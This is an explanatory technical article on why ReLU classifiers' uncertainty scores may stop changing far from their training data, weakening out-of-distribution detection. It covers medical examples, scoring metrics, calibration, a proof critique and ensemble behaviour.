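# Overgeneralised uncertainty as a cause of failure in out-of-distribution detection

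## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs to a machine-learning model that do not resemble its training data. It matters because a model returns a prediction for any input in the right format, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, trained a model on records from Maasstad Ziekenhuis, a Rotterdam hospital that performs no heart surgery. The model predicted whether a patient leaving intensive care would return there or die within seven days. The team then ran it on heart-surgery patients from a university hospital in Amsterdam. It gave those patients an average risk of 6.0%, but only 2.2% of them returned or died. The average predicted chance of avoiding both outcomes was therefore 94% for the heart-surgery patients, close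 to the 93% for patients at the model's own hospital, so these averages did not show that the training data contained no patients of that kind.

That model consisted of decision trees, but most research on the problem concerns neural networks, which make comparable errors. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays of adults, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children, whose hearts are naturally larger relative to the chest. The younger the child, the more often the networks gave false positives.

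One safeguard is to use the model's own uncertainty. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) outputs a probability for each class, and when no class stands out, the software can pass the case to a doctor. This works for unfamiliar patients only if uncertainty rises as inputs become less like the training data. Many people expect that it does, or at least that it should. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), draft lecture notes for a course at the University of Groningen, still teaches that uncertainty from lack of knowledge should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it. The notes name model uncertainty as the first method to try for out-of-distribution detection.

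Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know your limits*, argue that this expectation fails for a structural reason in ReLU networks, a large family of classifiers whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Their theorem describes what happens when one feature of an input, such as blood pressure, grows without limit while the others stay fixed. If each of the network's class scores still depends on every feature far from the data, four widely used uncertainty scores each converge to a fixed value. This happens because the network becomes a single affine function far from the data, and the step that converts its outputs into probabilities flattens out. They conclude that the classifier extends its level of certainty from regions with data to regions without any, so its uncertainty scores cannot be used to tell the two apart. They call this overgeneralisation.

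The theorem is narrower than the conclusion, because a score that settles at a fixed value could settle at a high one, and a threshold would then flag every distant input. Ulmer and Cinà partly address this for a single network by showing that, under one further condition, it ends up giving a single class a probability of 1. They have no such result for several networks used together, and rely instead on plots of toy data and on earlier experiments. They claim only that detection is unreliable, and allow that it may succeed in places.

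The argument was first made to explain a result from a year earlier. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested a range of uncertainty methods on intensive-care records and found that almost none of them convincingly recognised unfamiliar patients.

### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Definitions vary in how different it must be. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work lacked a formal definition and gave a strict one. It requires that, for any percentage below 100, some region of the input space contains at least that percentage of the OOD data and practically none of the ID data. Ulmer and colleagues used a looser definition, under which any difference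 between the two input distributions is enough.

The choice of definition affects how to interpret a detector's failure. Suppose a second hospital's patients are on average five years older than the first's. Under the looser rule, all of them are OOD, yet most of them individually look just like patients in the training data. No score computed from one patient at a time could separate the two groups well. Under the strict definition, this kind of overlap can't explain a failure.

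The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, as when a network trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs. In semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a network that has only the classes "cat" and "dog" receives a picture of a fox.

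Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, and much of it holds that a detector should ignore covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer and a good classifier should give it. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject anything that deviates from its training data. The hospital setting behind the 2021 claim fits this exception. The model predicts death or survival, and no patient can have a third outcome, so unfamiliar patients are cases of covariate shift. The theorem also describes an extreme covariate shift. The usual image benchmarks mostly test for new classes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

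Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes near and far OOD datasets as those closer to or further from a given ID dataset in meaning. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. They could not separate near from far by meaning for the thousand classes of ImageNet, so they sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Far OOD data is therefore easier to detect for ImageNet partly because of how they sorted it.

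"Far" has a different meaning in the theorem, where it refers to numerical distance. A laboratory value entered in the wrong unit may be a thousand times the usual value. A picture of a digit is never far from a picture of a bird in this sense, because pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum.

### Four ways to score uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

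$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2 for survival and 0 for death, for instance, become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Two kinds of uncertainty can keep the largest probability low. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data. For example, two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and more records of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data would reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which would have less trouble with cats if it were trained on more pictures of them. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that ought to matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

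The probabilities of a single network do not show which kind is at work. Researchers therefore often use several networks, which they obtain by training the same design repeatedly (an ensemble) or by randomly switching off units at each pass (Monte Carlo dropout). Where the networks disagree, the training data evidently did not settle the answer. Write $p_c^{(k)}$ for the probability that network $k$ of $K$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ for the average over the networks. The entropy of a set of probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. The theorem covers these four scores:

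- Maximum softmax probability, also called confidence. As an uncertainty score it becomes $1 - \max_c \bar p_c$. With a single network, $\bar p$ is simply that network's output.
- Class variance, the spread of the networks' probabilities, averaged over classes: $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left(p_c^{(k)}\right)^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\right]$.
- Predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$.
- Mutual information, $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H\!\left(p^{(k)}\right)$.

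Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, with a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for two classes. Ulmer and Cinà reverse the two cases in their prose, but this error doesn't affect their theorem, which is about whether the scores stop changing.

Suppose three networks give patient A survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the first score is 0.4. The squares of the three probabilities average 0.42, and subtracting $0.6^2 = 0.36$ leaves a variance of 0.06. The variance for death is the same, so the class variance is also 0.06. The predictive entropy is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$. The individual networks have entropies of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, which average 0.536. The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this average, or 0.137. The table adds two patients on whom the networks agree.

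| Patient | Survival probabilities | 1 − confidence | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.673 | 0.137 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 |

Confidence and predictive entropy are identical for A and B, because both measure total uncertainty. Mutual information tells the two apart. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, write the relation as a sum: total uncertainty equals an aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual networks, plus an epistemic part, the mutual information. For A that is 0.536 plus 0.137, and for B it is 0.673 plus nothing. (They also divide the variance by one less than the number of networks, which would give A 0.09 instead of 0.06, so values from different papers are not always comparable.)

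Patient C is the most dangerous case because all four scores are low, so no detector built on them will flag the prediction even if C is unlike anyone in the training data. Patient B shows a less obvious risk. The networks can happen to agree on an unfamiliar patient, and mutual information is then zero even when the prediction is close to 50/50.

### How researchers grade a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two numbers usually used to summarise a detector's performance, and it does not depend on a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half.

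In a made-up example, four familiar patients have predictive entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and four unfamiliar patients have 0.08, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60. The unfamiliar patient has the higher entropy in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar patient, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

If the unfamiliar patients instead receive scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, they score higher in three of the 16 pairs and tie in one, so AUROC drops to 3.5/16, about 0.22. This is worse than random ranking, which would average 0.5, because the score tends to rank unfamiliar patients as less uncertain than familiar ones. Reversing the score would raise AUROC to 0.78, but only someone who already had examples of the unfamiliar patients would know to do that. Ulmer and colleagues found such reversed rankings when they deliberately corrupted hospital data.

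FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only four familiar patients, accepting 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.40. In the first set, one of the four unfamiliar patients passes, so FPR@95 is 25%. In the second set, all four pass, so it is 100%.

Some studies use the same name for the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. On the first set, this lowers the threshold to 0.08, which flags three of the four familiar patients, so the result is 75% instead of the 25% under the other convention. Readers can't tell which convention a study uses from which group it labels "positive". *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, labels OOD inputs as positive but sets the threshold using the ID data.

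A high AUROC does not rule out confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a dropout network on handwritten digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. Predictive entropy separated the digits from the clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, a good result that fits the common expectation, but some pictures of clothing still received very low entropy. Whether 0.97 is good enough depends on what happens to the inputs that pass.

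### How the claim differs from miscalibration

The 2021 claim differs from the usual complaint that neural networks are overconfident, which is about calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Yang and colleagues point out that calibration aims to represent the likelihood of being correct on in-distribution (ID) data only, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) score has to separate ID from OOD data.

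A classifier can have good calibration or good out-of-distribution detection without having both. If a classifier outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every familiar patient and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated on familiar data. But if it also outputs 0.9 for every unfamiliar patient, its detection AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is no better than chance. A second classifier outputs 0.99 for every familiar patient, though it gets only 80% of them right, and 0.7 for every unfamiliar one. It is poorly calibrated, but its confidence separates the two groups perfectly.

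The Rotterdam model comes close to the first of these. Dam and colleagues found that it predicted an average risk of 7.0% for its own hospital's patients, whose true rate was 7.1%, but still overstated the risk for heart-surgery patients almost threefold. To measure how unusual a patient was, they trained a separate network to reconstruct patient records and used its reconstruction error as the OOD score, rather than the model's predicted risk.

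Distribution shift can also affect calibration. After a covariate shift, inputs still have a right answer among the model's classes, so confidence can be compared with accuracy. Valdenegro-Toro shows that calibration error grows as image corruption gets more severe. When an input belongs to a new class, every answer the model can give is wrong, so any confidence is too much. Detection requires the scores of unfamiliar inputs to differ from those of familiar ones, and neither observation shows whether they do.

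Temperature scaling, the standard repair for miscalibration, divides all logits by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. In a two-class classifier, confidence depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same positive number does not change the ranking of patients by confidence, so AUROC stays the same even if calibration improves. With more than two classes, the ranking can change somewhat. Ulmer and colleagues included a temperature-scaled network among the two-class models they tested on hospital data, and it failed along with the others.

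## Why a single network's confidence stops changing far from its data

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network's confidence far from its training data therefore depends on the gaps between its logits there. In a ReLU network, each gap eventually changes linearly as the input moves away in a fixed direction. The proof uses only matrix multiplication and one fact about convex shapes.

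### A ReLU network is affine in pieces

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs that result. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums and adds constants, so its output is a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which is called an affine function.

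Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1, W_2, W_3$ and biases $b_1, b_2, b_3$. Let $\Phi_l$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The logits are

$$f(x) = W_3\Phi_2\big(W_2\Phi_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_3\Phi_2W_2\Phi_1W_1, \qquad a = W_3\Phi_2W_2\Phi_1b_1 + W_3\Phi_2b_2 + b_3.$$

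$V$ has one row per class and one column per feature. Its entry $v_{cd}$ is the slope of class $c$'s logit with respect to feature $d$, which is the amount the logit changes when the feature increases by one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) built their argument on this form in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and Ulmer and Cinà adopted it from them. Networks with convolutional or residual layers, skip connections, or average or max pooling also have this form, as do networks that use leaky ReLU, a variant that lets a fraction of each negative sum through.

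A different pattern of on and off units gives a different $V$ and $a$. The inputs that share a pattern form one linear region.

In a made-up example, a network has a single feature $x$ and two hidden units, which output $\max(0, x + 0.5)$ and $\max(0, x - 0.5)$. If $h$ is the sum of these outputs, the logit of class A is $0.5h$ and the logit of class B is $-0.25h$.

- Below $x = -0.5$ both units are off, so both logits are 0.
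- Between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ only one unit is on, and the logits are $0.5x + 0.25$ and $-0.25x - 0.125$.
- Above $0.5$ both units are on and $h = 2x$. The logits are $x$ and $-0.5x$, and the gap between them is $1.5x$.

### Why a moving point ends up in one region

Within a region, the condition that a given unit is on (or off) is a linear inequality, which holds on one side of a flat surface. A region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, so it is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The number of regions is finite, since $N$ units have at most $2^N$ on-off patterns. The made-up network has two units but only three regions, because its second unit is never on while its first is off.

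A point travelling outwards along a straight line can pass through each region only once. Each region is convex, so if the point left a region and later returned, the region would also contain the stretch in between, which contradicts the point having left. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

Hein and colleagues proved this for a point that moves away from the origin because all its features grow by the same factor. Ulmer and Cinà use the same reasoning when only one feature grows and the others stay fixed. The path then runs parallel to one axis, but it is still straight. (They move the feature by multiplying it, so its starting value must not be zero. In standardised data, where zero stands for the average, a perfectly average value would stay put.)

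The last region on the path extends to infinity. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains why training does not prevent this. Training reduces a network's error by placing the boundaries between regions at the points where the data bend. More boundaries beyond the data would not reduce that error, so the affine function in the outermost region continues unchanged.

### The gaps grow and the softmax flattens

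For $x$ above 0.5, the made-up network has a logit gap of $1.5x$, so with two classes the larger probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5x})$. The table shows this probability as $x$ increases. The last column shows it after dividing both logits by 3, as temperature scaling would.

| $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence | Change in confidence per unit of $x$ | Confidence at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
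| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.9994 | 0.0008 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.0000005 | 0.993 |

The gap keeps growing at the same rate, but confidence barely changes because it is already close to 1. Its rate of change is $1.5\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence, and the factor $1-p$ shrinks exponentially as $x$ grows. From $x = 10$ to $x = 10{,}000$, confidence rises by less than one part in a million. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, it rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 11, and beyond that point the score is the same however far away the input is.

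With more classes the calculation is much the same. The derivative of the probability $p_c$ with respect to the logit $z_{c'}$ is $p_c(1 - p_{c'})$ when $c = c'$ and $-p_c\,p_{c'}$ otherwise. Once one class has nearly all the probability, all these derivatives are close to zero. The slopes in $V$ are fixed within the region, so they do not grow to offset this.

With temperature scaling, confidence still approaches 1 far from the data. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature $T$ turns the gap into $1.5x/T$, which still grows without limit, so the network reaches the same confidence $T$ times farther out. At temperature 3, its confidence at $x = 30$ is what it would otherwise be at $x = 10$. Hein and colleagues draw the same conclusion about temperature, and add that rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, since inputs far from the data receive high confidence. One well-known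 detection method combines temperature scaling with a small adjustment of each input toward higher confidence, and they expect it to miss the same cases.

### Scaling the whole input or a single feature

The theorem of Hein and colleagues, their Theorem 3.1, makes this general. It assumes that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability approaches 1 as all features grow together:

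$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

Let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ for class $k$. In the final region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x$ plus a constant. If a single class $k$ has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the gap between its logit and every other grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1, as in the table.

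The words "almost every" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the largest value. These inputs lie on flat surfaces through the origin, where $(v_k - v_l)\cdot x = 0$, and an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of lying on one.

Scaling the whole input is an odd kind of shift for hospital data, because it multiplies a patient's age, blood pressure and every laboratory value by the same number. Ulmer and Cinà instead let one feature $d$ grow. Their two results for a single network both assume that $V$ has no zero entries in the final region.

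- Proposition 1 concerns the gradient of each class probability, the list of its rates of change with respect to all the features. As feature $d$ grows, the length of this gradient shrinks to zero: $\lim_{\alpha_d\to\infty} \lVert\nabla_x\, p_c\rVert_2 = 0$ for every class $c$.
- Proposition 2 adds the assumption that column $d$ of $V$ has no duplicate entries. One class then receives a probability that approaches 1.

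Proposition 1 covers small changes in the other features as well as the large change in one. If it holds, a patient with an extreme enough blood pressure gets almost the same prediction even when the other measurements change slightly. Theorem 1, which covers several networks together, relies on Proposition 1 for each network.

### What the propositions actually need

Ulmer and Cinà checked the zero-entry assumption on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. For one classifier, about 6.3% of the points they plotted had a $V$ with at least one zero, all in one unbounded region in the top right corner. They conclude that the assumption holds reasonably often. The percentage depends partly on how much of the plane they plotted, and whether $V$ contains a zero does not matter much. The gap between the logits of two classes stops growing when their slopes in the growing feature are equal,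 whether or not those slopes are zero. If the slopes are 1 and 0, the gap still grows by 1 per unit and confidence still approaches 1.

A check from the definitions shows that this affects Proposition 1. Take two features and let the logits be $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, so that

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A ReLU network can compute these exactly, since $x$ equals $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. The gap is $2x_2$, which does not involve $x_1$. The probability of the first class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-2x_2})$, and its gradient is $(0,\; 2p(1-p))$. However large $x_1$ becomes, the length of the gradient stays at $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ when $x_2 = 0$ and at 0.21 when $x_2 = 1$. But according to Proposition 1, the gradient should vanish as $x_1$ grows, because $V$ has no zero entries.

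The error in the published proof is in the step showing that softmax saturates. That step takes one logit to infinity and treats the others as if they did not grow with it. If two logits grow at the same rate, both go to infinity but the difference between them stays constant. Ulmer and Cinà noticed part of this problem, observing in a footnote that a column of equal entries makes the gradient with respect to that feature zero for every class. In the example, this is true of $x_1$, but the gradient with respect to $x_2$ remains nonzero.

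The repair is to require that one class have a strictly larger slope in the growing feature than every other class (or a strictly smaller one, if the feature moves towards minus infinity). The gaps between that class and the others then grow without limit, so its probability approaches 1 and the gradient vanishes. It is enough for both propositions, even if some of the other slopes are zero or equal to each other. Proposition 2 as published already implies this condition, because a column without duplicates has a unique largest entry.

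Even with the tie, the detector's score becomes constant along the path. In the example, confidence is 0.5 at $x_2 = 0$ and 0.88 at $x_2 = 1$, whatever the value of $x_1$. In the final region of any ReLU network, each logit has the form $s_c t + b_c$, where $t$ is the growing feature, $s_c$ is the slope of class $c$ and $b_c$ collects everything that stays fixed. As $t$ grows, the probability of every class whose slope is below the maximum goes to 0. The classes that share the maximum slope divide the probability in proportion to $e^{b_c}$, which does not depend on $t$. The probabilities therefore converge along the path without any assumption about $V$. The assumptions are needed only to show that confidence converges to 1 and that the other features stop affecting it too.

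Ties become visible at decision boundaries, where two classes are equally probable. In the half-moon plots, the gradient fades to zero over most of the area away from the data but remains large in strips that follow the boundaries outwards. Ulmer and Cinà explain that a path parallel to an axis eventually leaves such a strip if the strip is slanted. If the boundary is parallel to the axis, moving along it leaves the prediction unchanged. This requires the two slopes to be equal, but it does not require the zero in $V$ that Ulmer and Cinà expect. In the example above, the boundary is the line $x_2 = 0$, the path runs along it, and both slopes are 1.

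Hein and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they scale the whole input. If both features of the example are scaled by $\alpha$, the gap is $2\alpha x_2$, which grows in magnitude with $\alpha$ unless $x_2 = 0$. If only $x_1$ grows, the gap stays the same for every input.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extend the theorem to cases where only some features grow, but their condition is too weak. They study how a classifier behaves when it predicts a patient's condition years after its training data end, so that time grows while the brain scan stays fixed. They state that confidence approaches 1 for almost every input when any subset of the features grows, provided the full matrix $V$ has no identical rows. The rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ meet that condition, but confidence stays constant as $x_1$ grows because both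 rows have the same slope in $x_1$. The proof treats the fixed features as part of the bias of a smaller network and applies the theorem to that network. However, the smaller network keeps only the columns of $V$ for the growing features, so the rows must differ in those columns.

How much this matters depends on how common ties are in trained networks. Two nonzero slopes are unlikely to be exactly equal after training. Ties at zero are more plausible, because they only require every unit that responds to the growing feature to be off. This happens in the made-up network below $x = -0.5$, where both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues find identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Very small networks sometimes have flat outer regions. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks with one input and a single hidden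 layer, using a smooth relative of the ReLU, and one of them levelled off on one side. In a large network with many features, far more units would have to be off at once.

### How far out the flattening begins

The theorems don't specify how far an input must be from the data before confidence settles near its limit. If the two largest logit slopes are nearly equal, that distance can be far beyond any real input. In a two-class network, a confidence of 0.99 takes a logit gap of about 4.6. The gap reaches that size at about $x = 3$ if the slopes differ by 1.5, but only at about $x = 460$ if they differ by 0.01. If $x$ counts standard deviations from the average, a value entered in the wrong unit might be that far out, but an ordinary patient from another hospital would not.

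There is some evidence that trained networks reach their final affine function early. The finite number of regions guarantees only that predictions eventually become linear, but *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) gives a stronger result for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. Once outside the range of the data, these quickly approach a linear function along any direction from the origin. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, saw similar behaviour when they fitted ReLU networks to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the plain networks typically continued their trend at the edge. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but a classifier's logits come from the same kind of computation.

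Hoffmann and Klein go further and claim that confidence already reaches its limit a few years beyond the data. Their training data came from people examined in an Alzheimer's study between 2005 and 2008, who were healthy or had mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. A ReLU network that used only the current scan and the date had a calibration error (the average distance between confidence and accuracy) of 0.10 on other observations from those years. The error rose to 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022 and 0.55 on scans from 2023 to 2025, though the last group contained only 11 observations. This fits the theory, but the error would also rise if the network became much less accurate without becoming less confident.

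Their simulation gives a better idea of how close the network came to certainty. They generated artificial patients with ten disease stages and trained a network that also took each patient's history into account. The training period was just over one year, and they tested the network on dates outside it, up to about four and a half years away. On those dates its accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and its calibration error was 0.64. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at most 0.78, well short of certainty. For one patient, though, they plotted predictions far from the observed dates that put nearly all the probability on a single stage.

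*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared classifiers on a two-dimensional toy problem. Every fully connected ReLU network produced extreme probabilities on OOD inputs, while two Bayesian models of other kinds stayed near 0.5. The ReLU networks' average uncertainty away from the data was low or zero regardless of the number of training points. All the models were fairly well calibrated on ID data, so their behaviour there would not have revealed the difference.

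### Which networks the argument covers

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) proves that confidence can approach 1 only if the gaps between logits grow without limit. The paper points out that layer normalisation prevents this. This common step rescales the values in a layer separately for each input, so that their spread stays the same however large they were. Everything computed after it is therefore bounded, including the logits, and confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation limits the logits on the training set, but an input far enough from that set can still produce extremely large ones.

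Confidence can stop changing even when the logits are bounded. When Ziomek and colleagues added a single layer normalisation to their networks, the outputs soon levelled off outside the data instead of following the trend. If a classifier's logits level off in this way, its confidence also becomes constant, but at a value below 1.

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that many language models use. A single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other. Rocha and colleagues tested whether a whole network also grows on only one side by training 15 networks of various widths to fit $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3. Fourteen grew on both sides, and the other levelled off. One of the networks had 64 hidden units. The 34 with a positive input weight produced the growth on the right, and the 30 with a negative one produced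 the growth on the left. Its output followed nearly straight lines, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and $-5.93$ on the left. The networks had one input and no softmax, so this doesn't prove that the results hold for classifiers, but it suggests that the GELU alone doesn't stop confidence from levelling off far from the data. Language models usually combine the GELU with layer normalisation, and then the bound on the logits applies.

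The argument also applies only to features that can grow without bound. Ulmer and Cinà note that it has no direct counterpart for categorical features such as blood group, where there is no limit to take. Pixel values have a maximum, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, although they were able to make image classifiers nearly certain by scaling random pixels beyond the permitted range. Within that range, an unfamiliar image may still lie in a region where the gaps between the logits are small, and neither the theorem nor the two propositions determine how confident the network will be.

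## Whether ensembles and Bayesian networks escape the result

Ensembles and Bayesian networks might catch inputs that a single network misses, because several networks can each become certain far from the data and still disagree. If one network gives a patient a 100% chance of survival and another gives 0%, their average is 50%, and a detector that measures disagreement will flag the patient. Theorem 1 of Ulmer and Cinà also covers these methods, but the level at which their scores settle depends on how much the networks disagree.

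### The theorem for several networks

The theorem applies to $K$ ReLU networks, either the members of an ensemble or the variants that dropout produces from one network. Suppose one feature of the input grows while the others stay fixed. Each network has its own linear regions, but once the feature is large enough, the input stays in a single region of each network, and all $K$ networks are affine from then on. Let $V^{(k)}$ be the matrix of slopes of network $k$ in this final region. If none of the $K$ matrices contains a zero, then confidence, class variance, predictive entropy and mutual information each converge to a fixed value as the feature grows.

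The published proof works with gradients. By Proposition 1, the gradient of each class probability shrinks to zero in every network. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient of $\bar p_c$ shrinks to zero too. The chain rule then expresses the gradient of each score through these vanishing gradients. For the variance of class $c$, for instance,

$$\nabla\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(p_c^{(k)}\big)^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\Big] = \tfrac{2}{K}\sum_k p_c^{(k)}\,\nabla p_c^{(k)} - 2\,\bar p_c\,\nabla \bar p_c .$$

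The proof inherits the error in Proposition 1, which fails when two logits grow at the same rate. It also has a separate gap, because a vanishing gradient does not guarantee convergence. For example, $\sin(\ln x)$ keeps moving between $-1$ and $1$ as $x$ grows, although its slope shrinks to zero.

Neither problem affects the conclusion about the scores. The class probabilities of any ReLU network converge along the path, regardless of $V$. All four scores are continuous functions of the $K$ networks' probabilities, so they converge as well.

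### In the limit, the scores depend on a vote

Suppose that each network ends up giving all its probability to one class, as happens when one class has the steepest slope in the growing feature. Let $s_c$ be the share of networks for which that class is $c$. The average probability $\bar p_c$ then tends to $s_c$, and predictive entropy tends to $H(s)$. Mutual information tends to the same value, because it equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, which tends to zero. The confidence score tends to $1 - \max_c s_c$ and the class variance to $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c s_c(1 - s_c)$.

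Five networks and two classes allow only three outcomes:

| Votes | 1 − confidence | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A fixed score can therefore still be high. The largest possible mutual information for two classes is 0.69, and a 3–2 vote comes close. Even a 4–1 vote gives 0.50, more than three times the value for three networks that predict survival with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so most thresholds would flag it. After a 5–0 vote, all four scores have the lowest value they can take, so a detector could flag the input only by also flagging every familiar patient.

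Mutual information still has one advantage over predictive entropy, although the two have the same limit. A familiar patient whose two outcomes are equally likely has a predictive entropy of 0.69, higher than the 0.50 of a distant patient with a 4–1 vote. If the networks agree on the familiar patient's odds, that patient's mutual information is zero, so the distant patient scores higher.

How often the networks all agree depends on what they learned about the growing feature. If high blood pressure often preceded death in the training data, most networks have probably learned a steeper slope for death than for survival, so those networks will vote for death at extreme values. If a laboratory value had little to do with the outcome, either class may have the steeper slope, depending on the training run. An ensemble is therefore most likely to miss extreme values of the features that best predict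 the outcome.

Suppose each of five networks has a 0.9 probability of predicting death, independently of the others. All five will agree 59% of the time. If the probability is 0.5, they will all agree only 6% of the time. Using more networks helps, since 20 networks at 0.9 would all agree in 12% of cases, but only if their predictions are independent. The predictions of networks trained on the same data are not quite independent.

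### The half-moon plots

Ulmer and Cinà trained several kinds of model on 500 points from the half-moon dataset and plotted each model's uncertainty across the surrounding plane. The single network, which had three hidden layers of 25 units, was uncertain only in a strip along the decision boundary.

For Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information was lowest around the training points, as it should be, but the area of low uncertainty also extended outwards in a tube through regions with no training data. The tube was smaller for an ordinary ensemble and almost disappeared for an anchored ensemble, which pulls each member towards a different random set of weights during training to keep the members diverse. Class variance, by contrast, hardly changed across the plane except in the anchored ensemble. With predictive entropy, the uncertain strip was wider for the ensemble than for the single network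 and wider still with anchoring, but some areas of constant certainty remained.

Ulmer and Cinà attribute the difference between dropout and ensembles to how each method produces its networks. Dropout makes variations on one trained solution, while an ensemble's separate training runs often end in quite different solutions.

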